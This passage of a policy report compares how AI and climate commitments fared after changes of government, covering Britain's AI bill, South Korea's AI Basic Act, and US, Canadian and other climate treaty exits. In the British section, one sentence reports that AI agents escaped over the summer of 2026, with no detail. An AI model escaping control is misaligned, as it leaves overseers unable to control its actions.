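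Labour ministers said that the Conservatives had promised the money without putting it in the department's budget. If that is right, the projects lacked ratification in Putnam's broad sense. Labour could still have found the money, so not funding the projects was also its own choice. The announcement did not make clear whether the Edinburgh machine had a budget line, so a researcher planning to use it would have needed to ask.

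In June 2025, Labour restored the Edinburgh project with up to £750 million. It also promised £1 billion to expand Britain's public AI computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. The two commitments total up to £1.75 billion, more than Labour had shelved, though the spending periods differ. The main effect of the reversal was a ten-month delay. Labour had also wanted the computers, and the dispute was over who would pay for them and when.

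### Labour's promised law on the most powerful models

Labour has been much slower to keep its own promise. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its planned laws, the new government promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful AI models. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026), an opinion article by a campaigner for such a law, describes talk of a draft bill by the end of 2024 and of a consultation in late 2025. Neither had appeared by March 2026.

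The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, contained no AI bill either. techUK (2026), a trade association, noted that the speech came amid speculation about Prime Minister Keir Starmer's leadership. Andy Burnham, also of Labour, replaced him in July. AI seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office, according to a Financial Times article quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026).

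That changed in the autumn, after AI agents escaped over the summer and Britain's welfare department suffered a cyberattack that Burnham thought AI tools had probably made possible. A government spokesperson said in September that ministers "should not assume" existing rules would always be enough (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

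As of 1 December 2026, the British government had still not committed to new AI laws, according to Khan's *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026). A bill from Labour backbencher Alex Sobel would prohibit superintelligent AI, but it has no government support. Such bills rarely become law, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

The British government's nearest substitute for a law on the most powerful models is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services and data centres and would require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. On 19 October, ministers tabled an amendment on cyber incidents involving AI. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Telecompaper's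 *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a more modest aim, to understand how these incidents occur and prevent repeats, with the details left to later regulations and a consultation. Parliament has not yet passed the bill, which deals with only one of the dangers such a law could cover.

Lawyers at Lewis Silkin suspect that Britain has no AI law because of a "Washington effect", in which American caution about regulation made other governments less willing to intervene (Davé, 2026, *AI Report Card Update!*). This may help explain the lack of a law in 2025, when Britain also declined to sign the Paris declaration. It explains the first delay less well, since Labour missed the expected date for a draft bill before Trump took office.

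The lack of a law matters more to Britain's partners now that Burnham is seeking new international commitments. Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would call for developers to report incidents quickly and for independent experts to check how they manage risks, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). At home, Burnham has so far asked companies to be transparent and offered them the AI Security Institute's help with testing. He has also added £500 million for testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services, but this funding does not create any duty for companies to report incidents. If the G20 agreed to the compact, Britain would need either a new law or companies' voluntary cooperation to carry it out.

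### South Korea's AI Basic Act

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024. The National Assembly overturned it within hours and impeached him on 14 December, which suspended him from office. On 26 December it passed the AI Basic Act, reportedly by 260 votes to 1 with three abstentions. It also impeached the acting president on 27 December.

The government promulgated the law on 21 January 2025, to take effect a year later. In April the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, and on 3 June Lee Jae-myung, who had lost to Yoon in 2022, won the presidency. The law took effect under Lee on 22 January 2026. His Democratic Party had controlled the Assembly since before the crisis, so the law could not have passed without its votes.

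South Korea's act combines regulation with industrial policy. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with certain AI services and must label AI-generated content, with stricter rules for realistic fakes. Extra duties apply to very powerful models and to "high-impact" systems in fields such as energy, transport and lending. The act also provides a legal basis for the country's AI safety institute and, as Cho (2026) explains in *Could you be fined for AI content?*, for state support for research, start-ups, data centres and training. The science ministry said the act's main purpose was to grow the domestic industry.

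The rules were light when they took effect. The government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, was powerful enough to fall under the safety duties, and that no domestic service yet counted as high-impact. The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that the government will fine companies only if they ignore an order to correct a breach. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. AIDA's lowest maximum fine, C$10 million, was several hundred times higher.

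The government has put even these fines on hold. It planned to carry out no investigations and impose no penalties for at least a year from January 2026, and officials said they might extend the period.

Businesses still complained. *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (Mok, 2026) reports that an association of Korean start-ups surveyed 101 AI companies and found that 98% had no system for complying with the law. The association is an interested party, but its survey suggests that companies needed the grace period. The ministry can also take up to 60 days to decide whether a system is high-impact, which could delay new products.

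The Assembly has since added to the law with amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026. They require public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy, and they provide help for people who have difficulty using AI (Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026)). Lee also proposed 10.1 trillion won of AI spending for 2026, about three times the previous year's amount.

### Why the Korean law survived

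| Plan | Stage at the change of government or leader | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canada's AIDA | In committee, with no final vote | Dead, with no replacement |
| Britain's £1.3 billion of computing projects | Announced, but unfunded according to Labour | Edinburgh machine funded again, with up to £750 million |
| Labour's law on the most powerful models | Promised, with no bill when Burnham took over | Still no government bill |
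| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Enacted, with a fixed starting date | In force, with a grace period on fines |

In all four cases, the outcome is consistent with whether the commitment had become law before the new government took office. The Korean law took effect without any action by Lee, whereas Carney would have had to use parliamentary time to revive AIDA. The British projects had no legal protection when Labour took office, and the commitment Burnham inherited was only a sentence in a speech.

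But enactment alone cannot be enough to protect South Korea's AI act, because Lee's party had the votes to repeal it. Canada had a statute on meeting its Kyoto climate target and still gave notice in 2011 that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol. Cross-party support helps to explain why the Korean law was safer. To repeal it, Lee's party would have had to oppose a law that nearly all its own legislators had just supported, and it would have gained no obvious advantage over its rivals.

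Canada and Britain show less about cross-party votes. Trudeau's minority government needed votes from other parties to pass AIDA, which probably slowed the bill, and it never reached a final vote. But his party did not revive it after winning again, so the opposition cannot be the whole explanation. In Britain, Labour could have used its large majority to pass an AI bill without opposition votes. Its failure to introduce one looks more like a choice by ministers than an involuntary defection.

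Shared industrial aims explain what happened to AI spending better than what happened to AI regulation. Labour shelved the Edinburgh supercomputer, but the project was easy to bring back because both main British parties wanted it. In Canada, Carney kept funding AI but dropped AIDA. South Korea had put its AI rules in the same act as its support for industry, so a government that liked the support had a reason to keep the act, though it could still have removed the rules by amendment. Combining subjects in one bill does not always help rules survive. AIDA was tied to a privacy reform that Carney also wanted, and he separated them.

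The Korean rules also survived partly because they have required little so far. Both main parties could accept duties that applied to no existing frontier model and carried a maximum fine of $20,000. If the government keeps extending the grace period after January 2027, the law will remain in force but become an implementation failure.

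## The United States in the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement

South Korea's AI law survived a change of president partly because both main parties had voted for it. American climate policy has rarely had support from both parties since the 1990s. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 but never ratified it, and it has joined and left the Paris Agreement of 2015 twice. In February 2027 it is also due to leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty under which both agreements were made.

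### The Senate's warning before Kyoto

The 1992 convention commits its members to act on climate change but sets no targets for cutting emissions. President George H. W. Bush sent it to the Senate, which approved it without opposition. During the hearings, his administration told senators that it would also seek their approval for any later protocol with binding targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements on Climate Change* (2010).

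In Berlin in 1995, the convention's members, including the United States, agreed to negotiate new commitments for industrialised countries but not for developing ones. On 12 June 1997, the Democratic senator Robert Byrd and the Republican senator Chuck Hagel introduced a resolution against signing any agreement that would limit the emissions of industrialised countries but not those of developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The Senate passed the Byrd–Hagel resolution on 25 July by 95 votes to 0, with five senators not voting (U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997)).

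The resolution did not bind the president, but it made approval look very unlikely. A treaty that broke its conditions would have needed 67 votes, so even if all five absent senators had supported it, 62 of the 95 who had voted for the resolution would have had to accept it too. Later that year, a speech in the Congressional Record warned that there was "simply no way" for the terms under negotiation to meet the resolution's conditions.

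The other governments could have foreseen the problem. Byrd (1998), in *Global Climate Change*, told the Senate afterwards that several senators, including Hagel, had travelled to Kyoto with the American delegation. But foreign diplomats had a reason to discount the warning as a bargaining tactic. Byrd hoped the resolution would give the American side more clout, according to CEI's *Vol. I, No. 4*, a newsletter from a free-market think tank. A vote with no opponents also suggests that senators supported the resolution for different reasons. Some wanted to stop the treaty, while others could treat the resolution as a demand for a broader treaty.

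President Bill Clinton signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. He said he would wait until major developing countries agreed to participate meaningfully, which they did not do while he was in office. His successor, George W. Bush, rejected the protocol in March 2001.

Kyoto fits poorly with Iida's explanation that ratification fails because negotiators do not know what their legislature will accept. The Senate had published its conditions more than four months before the talks ended. Clinton's government seems to have hoped that either the developing countries or the Senate would change their minds. The failure to ratify under Clinton was close to an involuntary defection, although the Senate never voted on the protocol. Bush opposed the protocol himself, so his rejection of it was voluntary.

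### What the other governments conceded at Kyoto

By then the other governments had made concessions to keep the United States in. Shortly before the summit, Fletcher (1997) reported in *Global Climate Change Treaty* that the United States wanted the protocol to cover six greenhouse gases. The European Union had proposed three, but the final text covered six. It also let countries trade emission allowances and measured their emissions as an average over 2008–12 instead of in a single year, both of which the United States had wanted. The United States also compromised, accepting a target 7% below its 1990 emissions after first offering only to return to the 1990 level.

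Bush's rejection did not undo these concessions, and it gave other countries more bargaining power. The protocol could take effect only after it was ratified by industrialised countries that together had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. The United States had produced about 36% and Russia about 17%, so without them the other countries could reach only about 47%. The remaining governments therefore had to wait for Russia, which ratified in 2004, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

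### Paris without a Senate vote

American negotiators tried to avoid the same outcome in Paris. They wanted a deal that was not legally binding, partly because a binding one would have needed a Senate vote that it was unlikely to win (Exchange Monitor's *Climate Envoy*). John Barrasso, a Republican senator, called this "a calculated end-run around Congress". In October 2015 senators introduced a resolution to treat any Paris deal as a treaty that needed the Senate's consent, and it went to committee (Legilist's *SRES 290*, 2015). Other countries again had a public warning, this time that many Republicans would not feel bound by what Barack Obama signed.

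The Paris Agreement legally requires each country to submit a climate target every five years and "pursue domestic mitigation measures" aimed at achieving it. But each country chooses its own target and is not obliged to reach it. On the last day of the talks, American lawyers noticed that the draft said rich countries "shall" make economy-wide cuts in emissions. The other governments let them change the word to "should", because a legal duty to make such cuts could have forced Obama to seek the Senate's approval.

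Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia University, told Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) that Obama regarded the Paris Agreement as imposing no binding legal obligations on the United States. That description fits the targets better than the reporting duties, which are binding. A second argument, which does cover those duties, is that the agreement elaborates a convention the Senate had already approved. Obama could also claim to have kept the 1992 promise, since it concerned binding targets.

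The Paris Agreement partly met the first objection in the Byrd–Hagel resolution, because China and India also had to submit targets. But its design left it with little legal protection in the United States. Obama had joined without the Senate's consent, so almost nobody disputed that Trump could withdraw without it.

### Article 28 and the two exits

Under Article 28 of the Paris Agreement, a country can give notice of withdrawal only after the agreement has been in force there for three years, and it remains a member for another year after giving notice. The dates in the table come mainly from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement* (2025).

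| | First exit | Second exit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement in force for the US | 4 November 2016 | 19 February 2021 |
| Trump announces withdrawal | 1 June 2017 | 20 January 2025 |
| End of the three-year bar on notice | 4 November 2019 | February 2024 |
| Formal notice | 4 November 2019 | 27 January 2025 |
| Exit | 4 November 2020 | 27 January 2026 |
| From announcement to exit | 3 years and 5 months | 1 year and 1 week |

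The Paris Agreement took effect four days before Trump won his first election, so he could not withdraw the United States until almost the end of his term. The withdrawal took effect the day after the 2020 election, which he lost. Joe Biden signed the papers to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States became a member again 30 days later, after 107 days outside the agreement.

When Trump returned to office in 2025, the three-year bar had already expired. His order declared that the United States would consider its withdrawal effective immediately. The UN nevertheless recorded an exit date one year after the notice (United Nations' *United States of America* (2025)).

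The bar on withdrawal delayed the first exit so long only because Obama joined near the end of his presidency. Biden rejoined at the start of his, so the bar expired while he was still in office. If a future president rejoins immediately, the bar will again expire before the end of that president's term.

Article 28 did more to keep the United States in the agreement than to keep its climate policy in place. In June 2017 Trump said he would stop carrying out the agreement at once, and his administration made no further payments to the main UN climate fund. Partners had more than three years' warning of the legal exit but almost none of the change in policy. American officials kept attending the climate talks during Trump's first term, but in 2025, while the United States was again a member waiting to leave, they skipped the annual summit in Belém, Brazil.

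### Leaving the 1992 convention

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations and agreements, including the 1992 convention, which no other country has left. The UN received the formal notice on 27 February, and the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027 (United Nations' *United States of America* (2026)).

In December 2026 the United States is therefore still legally a member of the convention, but it has largely stopped participating. In 2025 it failed to submit its national emissions inventory, which the convention requires. It has stopped paying its share of the convention's core budget, usually about 22%, and the philanthropist Michael Bloomberg and others have promised to cover the gap. It took no part in the negotiations at the November 2026 summit in Antalya, Turkey. A delegation from Congress, announced the day after the midterms,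 went instead. Representative Sean Casten said it would serve an "important diplomatic function" (Al-Monitor's *US lawmakers will go to UN climate talks in Turkey* (2026)), but members of Congress cannot negotiate for the United States.

Lawyers disagree about whether Trump can withdraw from the convention on his own, because the Senate approved it. The courts have avoided deciding whether a president can leave such a treaty alone, first in the case about Carter and the Taiwan treaty and again in 2002, when a federal court dismissed a challenge to George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, expect the climate withdrawal to stand as well. They cite a 2018 restatement of American foreign relations law, under which a president may withdraw if international law allows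 it and Congress or the Senate has not limited the power beforehand.

Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, argues that leaving an agreement should require the same kind of approval as joining it. No court has adopted his rule. Congress could also restrict the president by statute, as it did for the NATO treaty in 2023. In *Trump withdrawal from bedrock UN climate treaty raises legal questions* (Volcovici, 2026), the law professor Curtis Bradley said Congress was unlikely to do so for the climate convention. The midterms have not made it much more likely, because the new Congress will sit for less than two months before the exit takes effect and the Democrats do not have the votes to override a veto.

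A later president's ability to rejoin matters more to partners, because only members of the UN climate convention can belong to the Paris Agreement. Jean Galbraith, a law professor, argues that the Senate's 1992 approval of the convention still stands and would let a president rejoin it without another vote. The convention would take effect for the United States after 90 days and the Paris Agreement 30 days after that, so a president who took office in January 2029 could be back in both by late May.

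Oona Hathaway of Yale Law School sees a precedent in Carter's decision to rejoin the International Labour Organization in 1980 without asking Congress. But Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at Cambridge, told Carbon Brief that she thinks a new Senate vote would be necessary and that there is "no way back now". Galbraith's theory has never been tested in court. Gerrard suggests that judges who refuse to rule on leaving might also refuse to rule on rejoining (Inside Climate News' *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate*). Presidents could then keep leaving and rejoining unless Congress cancelled the 1992 approval.

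### Payments to the Green Climate Fund

The Green Climate Fund finances climate projects in developing countries. Obama promised it $3 billion in 2014, and his administration paid $1 billion. Trump paid nothing in his first term. Biden paid another $1 billion in 2023, which left a third of Obama's pledge unpaid (E&E News' *5 things to know about Biden’s $1B climate payment*).

At the fund's pledging conference that October, the United States offered no new money and blamed "uncertainty in our budget processes" (The Express Tribune). Two months later, the Biden administration pledged $3 billion for 2024–27 (Sabin Center, *Treasury Announces Pledge for Green Climate Fund*), but it paid none of this before Trump returned to office. In early 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio cancelled the unpaid $4 billion, which included Biden's $3 billion and the last $1 billion of Obama's pledge (Mathiesen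 2025, *Trump rescinds $4B in US pledges for UN climate fund*). In January 2026, the United States left the fund and gave up its seat on the board (Green Climate Fund 2026).

The United States has therefore paid $2 billion of the $6 billion it promised. The table compares this with what other donors pledged, using the Green Climate Fund's *Status of Pledges and Contributions* (2026). Each round has its own exchange rates, so comparisons between rounds are approximate.

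| Fundraising round | US pledge | US payment | Pledges by all other donors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | $3 billion | $2 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2019 | None | None | $9.9 billion |
| 2023 | $3 billion | None | $10.5 billion |

Biden's unpaid pledge was partly an involuntary defection in Putnam's sense, because Congress has to approve such spending and Republicans controlled the House when he made the pledge. Trump's cancellation was a successor reversal, and it also changed the fund's accounts. The Green Climate Fund's *Status of Pledges and Contributions* (2023) put the total announced in the first round at $10.3 billion. The 2026 edition puts it at $9.32 billion and lists an American pledge of $2 billion, paid in full, so someone who read only that edition would think the United States had kept its promise.

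Other donors' pledges rose by about 35% between the first two rounds despite the American default, and Germany and Britain both doubled theirs in their own currencies. These donors may have planned to give more anyway, so the increase does not prove that they were compensating for the United States. Australia, however, gave A$200 million in the first round and pledged nothing in the second. Pledges also grew more slowly in 2023, and the next round comes at a bad time because many rich countries have cut their aid budgets (Climate Funds Update (2026)).

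### Whether other countries left or weakened their targets

No other country had left the Paris Agreement as of 11 April 2025, according to a Congressional Research Service report on the US withdrawal. In January 2026, the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, made the stronger claim that "all other nations are stepping forward together" (UN Climate Change's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026)), but the evidence on targets supports only a weaker claim.

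In 2022 a UN review found that 74% of the countries that had submitted new or updated targets had made them stronger. This is mildly reassuring about the effect of the first US exit, but the United States had already rejoined by then, so the finding is little evidence of how other countries would respond to a long absence. A second review, in November 2024, found "stagnation" in the combined ambition of all targets. The second exit cannot have caused this, because Trump had not yet returned to office. Seventeen countries submitted targets in the eleven weeks after his January 2025 order to withdraw, but new targets were due that year.

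Researchers who expect a US withdrawal to have little effect on other countries point out that targets under the Paris Agreement are not reciprocal. Each country chooses its own, and nothing in the agreement lets it emit more because another has left. Others worry that governments will find it harder to justify costly cuts at home while the second-largest emitter does nothing. The figures in this debate often don't measure how other countries would react. A 2024 study cited by the Congressional Research Service calculated that emission cuts under the agreement would be 38% smaller without the United States, but it assumed that every other country would meet its target, so the result shows only the size of the American share.

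Experts also disagree about how American absence affects the negotiations. Sue Biniaz, a former American climate negotiator, told Carbon Brief that the United States had often acted as a broker and that agreement might be harder without it. Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, thought Trump's officials would only have caused trouble. *The UN Climate Summit Has Failed* (Fox, 2026), a personal newsletter, reports that the Antalya summit ended without its central agreement after Saudi Arabia and Russia refused to mention a move away from fossil fuels. Nobody can know whether American diplomats would have wanted a compromise or been able to find one.

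The clearest case of the United States weakening other countries' climate policy involved direct pressure. In 2025 the Trump administration threatened tariffs and visa restrictions against governments and negotiators who supported a plan at the International Maritime Organization to cut emissions from shipping. Member governments then failed to agree and postponed the plan. The United States has not said it will leave the organization.

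## Climate withdrawals by Canada, Australia and other democracies

The United States is the only country to have left the Paris Agreement, but other democracies have also dropped climate commitments after a change of government. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol. Australia stayed in it but repealed the carbon price it was using to cut emissions. Presidents of Brazil and Argentina threatened to leave the Paris Agreement, but both countries stayed. The table lists treaty membership and domestic policy separately because one can change without the other.

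| Country and period | Treaty membership | Policy at home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canada, 2006–12 | Left Kyoto | Government refused to pursue its target |
| Australia, 2013–14 | Stayed in Kyoto | Repealed its carbon price |
| Japan and New Zealand, after 2012 | Stayed in Kyoto without a new target | Set their own targets outside it |
| Brazil, 2019–22 | Threatened to leave Paris, stayed | Deforestation rose sharply |
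| Argentina, since 2023 | Threatened to leave Paris, stayed | Weakened its environmental institutions |

### Canada's exit from Kyoto

Jean Chrétien's Liberal government ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, committing Canada to average emissions 6% below the 1990 level over 2008–12. The Liberals governed for three more years without a workable plan for meeting this target. Stephen Harper's Conservatives took office in 2006 and said they would not try to meet it. By 2009 Canadian emissions were about 17% above the 1990 level, or about 24% above the target (117 / 94 ≈ 1.24). *Canada out of Kyoto*, in Maclean's, notes that neither party's government met the targets.

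On 12 December 2011, the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada was leaving the Kyoto Protocol. According to Maclean's, he said outside the House of Commons that the decision "formalizes what we've said since 2006". Withdrawal took a year, so Canada had to give notice by the end of 2011 to be out before the target period closed, and it did so with about two weeks to spare.

Kent blamed the Liberals for accepting a target without a plan to meet it. A commentary in the Toronto Star's *Hitting Bottom* (2011) called this part of a "familiar chain of justifications", and the Conservatives had by then been in office for almost six years. Both parties share the responsibility, because the Liberals had already failed to implement the commitment and Harper's government cancelled the policy in 2006. His government didn't give notice of withdrawal from the treaty until five years later,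 so a partner who waited for that notice learned very late that Canada had given up.

### The claim of $14 billion in savings

Kent said leaving would save Canada about $14 billion. China Daily (2011) reported this as a saving in penalties, but the protocol had no fines. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period, and lost the right to sell emission allowances. Canada had already said in 2010 that it would not accept new Kyoto commitments (Dawn, *Canada withdraws from Kyoto Protocol*, 2011), so it would have had no new target from which to deduct the shortfall.

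The Globe and Mail described the $14 billion more accurately, as the cost of buying carbon credits abroad (Society of Environmental Journalists' *Canada Formally Abandons Kyoto Protocol on Climate Change* (2011)). A rough calculation shows what price this assumes. Canada emitted about 590 million tonnes in 1990. If its emissions stayed 17% above that level for five years, it would miss the target by 23% of 1990 emissions each year:

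590 × 0.23 × 5 ≈ 680 million tonnes.

Covering that gap for $14 billion works out at about $20 a tonne. UN-approved credits were selling for less than half that in December 2011, although such a large purchase would have raised the price. The $14 billion was therefore a high estimate of the cost of keeping the promise in full. Canada could also have stayed in the protocol, missed its target and bought nothing, but it would have faced a formal finding that it had failed to comply.

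Canadian law did not prevent the exit. In 2007, when Harper led a minority government, the opposition parties passed a statute requiring a plan to meet the target, but a federal court declined to enforce it the following year. The Conservatives won a majority in May 2011 and repealed the statute in June 2012. A month later the same court rejected a law professor's challenge to the withdrawal.

China heavily criticised Canada's decision, according to DW's *Quitting Kyoto* (2011). Kent replied to critics that a treaty that did not limit American or Chinese emissions could not work. No other country followed Canada out of the protocol. Governments had just agreed in Durban to negotiate a new agreement covering all countries, which Kent supported. Canada joined the resulting Paris Agreement after the Liberals returned to power.

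### Australia's carbon price

A change of government first brought Australia into the Kyoto Protocol. John Howard's conservative government had negotiated a generous target, which let emissions rise to 8% above their 1990 level, but refused to ratify the treaty. Kevin Rudd of the Labor Party signed the ratification papers on 3 December 2007, the day he took office.

Australia's Labor government introduced a carbon price in July 2012, starting at A$23 a tonne. Tony Abbott's conservative coalition promised to abolish it, won the 2013 election and repealed it in July 2014. Abbott did this without leaving the Kyoto Protocol, and he didn't need to leave because the protocol limited a country's emissions but let it choose how to cut them. He replaced the carbon price with a fund that paid companies to reduce their emissions.

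The repeal did end Australia's carbon market agreement with the European Union. In 2012 the two had agreed to link their markets from 2015, so that Australian companies could use European allowances. Unlike Australia's Kyoto membership, the link depended on the domestic law that set a carbon price.

Abbott also wanted to abolish a public bank for clean energy and the authority that advised the government on climate targets. The Senate refused because a small party whose votes he needed supported repealing the carbon price but wanted to keep both bodies.

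### Japan and New Zealand decline new targets

Each country could decide whether to accept a second Kyoto target for the years after 2012. Japan announced in 2010 that it would not, objecting that the protocol put no limits on the United States or China. New Zealand made the same choice in 2012 and set a target under the 1992 UN climate convention instead. Both countries remained members of the protocol and met their first targets, partly by counting carbon absorbed by forests. Japan also used credits bought abroad.

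Neither refusal broke a promise or followed directly from an election. The party in power when Japan announced its decision had itself pledged in 2009 to cut emissions by 25% from their 1990 level by 2020, if other major economies also acted. In 2013 Shinzo Abe's new government replaced that pledge with a target that allowed emissions slightly above the 1990 level. Any government would have struggled to keep the old pledge, because Japan had shut down its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident.

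### Bolsonaro's threat to leave Paris

Jair Bolsonaro threatened to take Brazil out of the Paris Agreement while running for president in 2018, but softened his position before the final vote. He took office in January 2019 and never gave notice of withdrawal. Brazil did drop its offer to host the 2019 UN climate summit, at his request.

Brazilian farm exporters feared losing customers in Europe. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, had also said that he would not support a trade agreement between the EU and Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, if Brazil left the Paris Agreement. In June 2019 the two blocs reached a deal in principle that included a commitment to carry out the Paris Agreement.

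Brazil stayed in the Paris Agreement, but this did little to protect the Amazon. The area cleared each year grew from about 7,500 square kilometres in 2018 to about 13,000 in 2021. European governments then held up the EU-Mercosur trade deal, partly because of the deforestation, but Bolsonaro did not change his policies.

Brazil's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the Paris Agreement is a human rights treaty, which ranks above ordinary statutes, and ordered the government to resume operating its climate fund. The ruling came in Bolsonaro's final months in office, so it cannot explain why he had kept Brazil in the agreement until then. It would make a future withdrawal harder to defend in court.

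### Milei's threat to leave Paris

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, recalled his negotiators from the UN climate summit in November 2024. His foreign minister, Gerardo Werthein, then said the government was reconsidering its climate strategy but had not decided to leave the Paris Agreement (The Washington Post's *Argentina President Javier Milei considers exiting Paris agreement with Trump*). In February 2025, days after announcing that Argentina would quit the World Health Organization, Milei told a French newspaper that he was considering leaving the Paris Agreement too (Buenos Aires Times' *Milei says he’s considering taking Argentina out of Paris Agreement*).

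He carried out only one of these exits. Argentina completed its withdrawal from the WHO in March 2026, according to Channels TV's *Argentina Withdraws From World Health Organization* (2026), but it remains in the Paris Agreement. By 6 November 2026 it had sent the UN a new climate commitment, two years late, and appointed a delegation to that month's summit in Turkey. Avramow reports in *Falta de ambición* (2026) that the new commitment loosens the country's emissions limit.

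Trade is a plausible reason for the difference. In December 2024 the EU and Mercosur finished renegotiating their trade agreement and added a clause under which each side "shall remain a party, in good faith" to the Paris Agreement. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, called this an "essential element" of the deal, so a breach could lead to the deal being partly or fully suspended (Eunews (2025)). Milei wanted the deal, and Argentina was the first Mercosur country to complete its domestic procedures for it (Infobae's *El acuerdo entre la Unión Europea y el Mercosur entrará en vigor* (2026)).

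Some lawyers doubt that the clause has much force. According to *Legal analysis sustainability EU Mercosur Agreement*, it is vague, and the EU is highly unlikely to suspend the deal over climate cooperation or even to be able to use the threat of suspension as credible pressure. Suspending the deal would mean giving up Europe's own trade benefits. It is also uncertain whether the clause applies yet, since only the trade part of the agreement has been in use since 1 May 2026 (Petrov (2026), in *EU-Mercosur Trade Deal and Its 99,000-Tonne Beef Quota*).

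But while ratification is incomplete, the EU can punish an exit more simply by refusing to approve the deal. The European Parliament cannot vote until the EU's top court has ruled on the deal's legality, which could take until early 2028, according to MercoPress' *EU-Mercosur deal, six months on* (2026). Until then, Argentina has more to lose from leaving Paris than the wording of the clause suggests. WHO membership had no such link to a trade deal. One comparison cannot settle the matter, though, because the two exits also differed in their domestic politics.

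Argentina is also applying to join the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that examines whether applicants are weakening their climate policies. The Infobae opinion article *Milei dice querer entrar al mundo, pero ignora hacia dónde va* (2026) argues that Milei's record undermines both the application and the trade deal.

Veronica Geese, the energy secretary of Santa Fe province, told DW that Argentina could not leave the Paris Agreement because it was "reinforced by law". Argentina's exit from the WHO weakens that argument, because its Congress had also approved WHO membership by law. Geese also said that provinces such as hers would continue their own climate programmes. Such programmes limit the damage from a hostile president, but a province cannot keep the country in a treaty.

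These pressures did little to protect climate policy within Argentina. Climate Action Tracker, a research group that rates national policies, found that environmental institutions had weakened under Milei. It still raised the country's rating, and thought Argentina could meet its 2030 target with current policies, because a recession had cut emissions and the government had revised its data (Ámbito's *COP31 de Turquía*). A partner looking only at membership and emissions would therefore overrate Argentina's climate policy.

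### Australia's opposition and the EU trade deal

In November 2025 Australia's opposition Liberal Party dropped the goal of net zero emissions by 2050, which Scott Morrison had adopted as Liberal prime minister in 2021. Its coalition partner, the Nationals, had dropped the goal days earlier (Japan Today, *Australia's opposition ditches commitment to net zero emissions*). The Liberals said then that they would stay in the Paris Agreement, but *Coalition's climate backsliding sells the young short*, a Lowy Institute commentary published on 18 November 2026, accuses the coalition of hedging on climate commitments.

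Australia's Labor government concluded a trade agreement with the EU in March 2026. In *Arrested Development*, mikenewman8200, a critic of the deal, quotes the European Commission's summary as putting the Paris Agreement "on a par with human rights obligations", so a serious breach could in theory lead to suspension. The opposition wanted to renegotiate the climate commitments as well as the beef quotas (Euractiv, *Le ministre australien du commerce met en garde*). The Nationals' leader, Matt Canavan, called the deal "a sneaky backdoor" to net zero (Hannam 2026, *Canavan "cannot have it both ways" on net zero and free trade*), and some of his own coalition colleagues questioned his position.

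Labor has no majority in the Senate, but on 1 December the Greens announced that they would support the Australia-EU trade deal, which gives it enough votes to pass in 2027 (Beef Central's *Greens back Australia-EU Free Trade Agreement's ratification* (2026)). The Greens welcomed the same climate provisions that had lost the deal votes among the opposition (The Point's *Greens clear path for Australia-EU trade deal, backing climate provisions* (2026)). If the deal takes effect, a future conservative government could still leave the Paris Agreement, but doing so would put Australia's access to the European market at risk.

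### New Zealand's coalition talks

In New Zealand, the threat of withdrawal comes from smaller parties in the governing coalition. New Zealand First wants to leave the Paris Agreement. ACT would leave unless the country submits a revised target, and wants to repeal the law that sets the domestic net zero goal, according to NEWS WIRE's *Opportunity says the status quo on climate would meet its coalition bottom* (2026). Prime Minister Christopher Luxon, of the larger National Party, said in August that staying was non-negotiable (Otago Daily Times' *Staying in Paris climate deal non-negotiable in coalition negotiations, Luxon says*) and warned about the effect of leaving on exports. New Zealand's trade agreement with the EU, in force since 2024, allows trade sanctions for serious breaches of the Paris Agreement.

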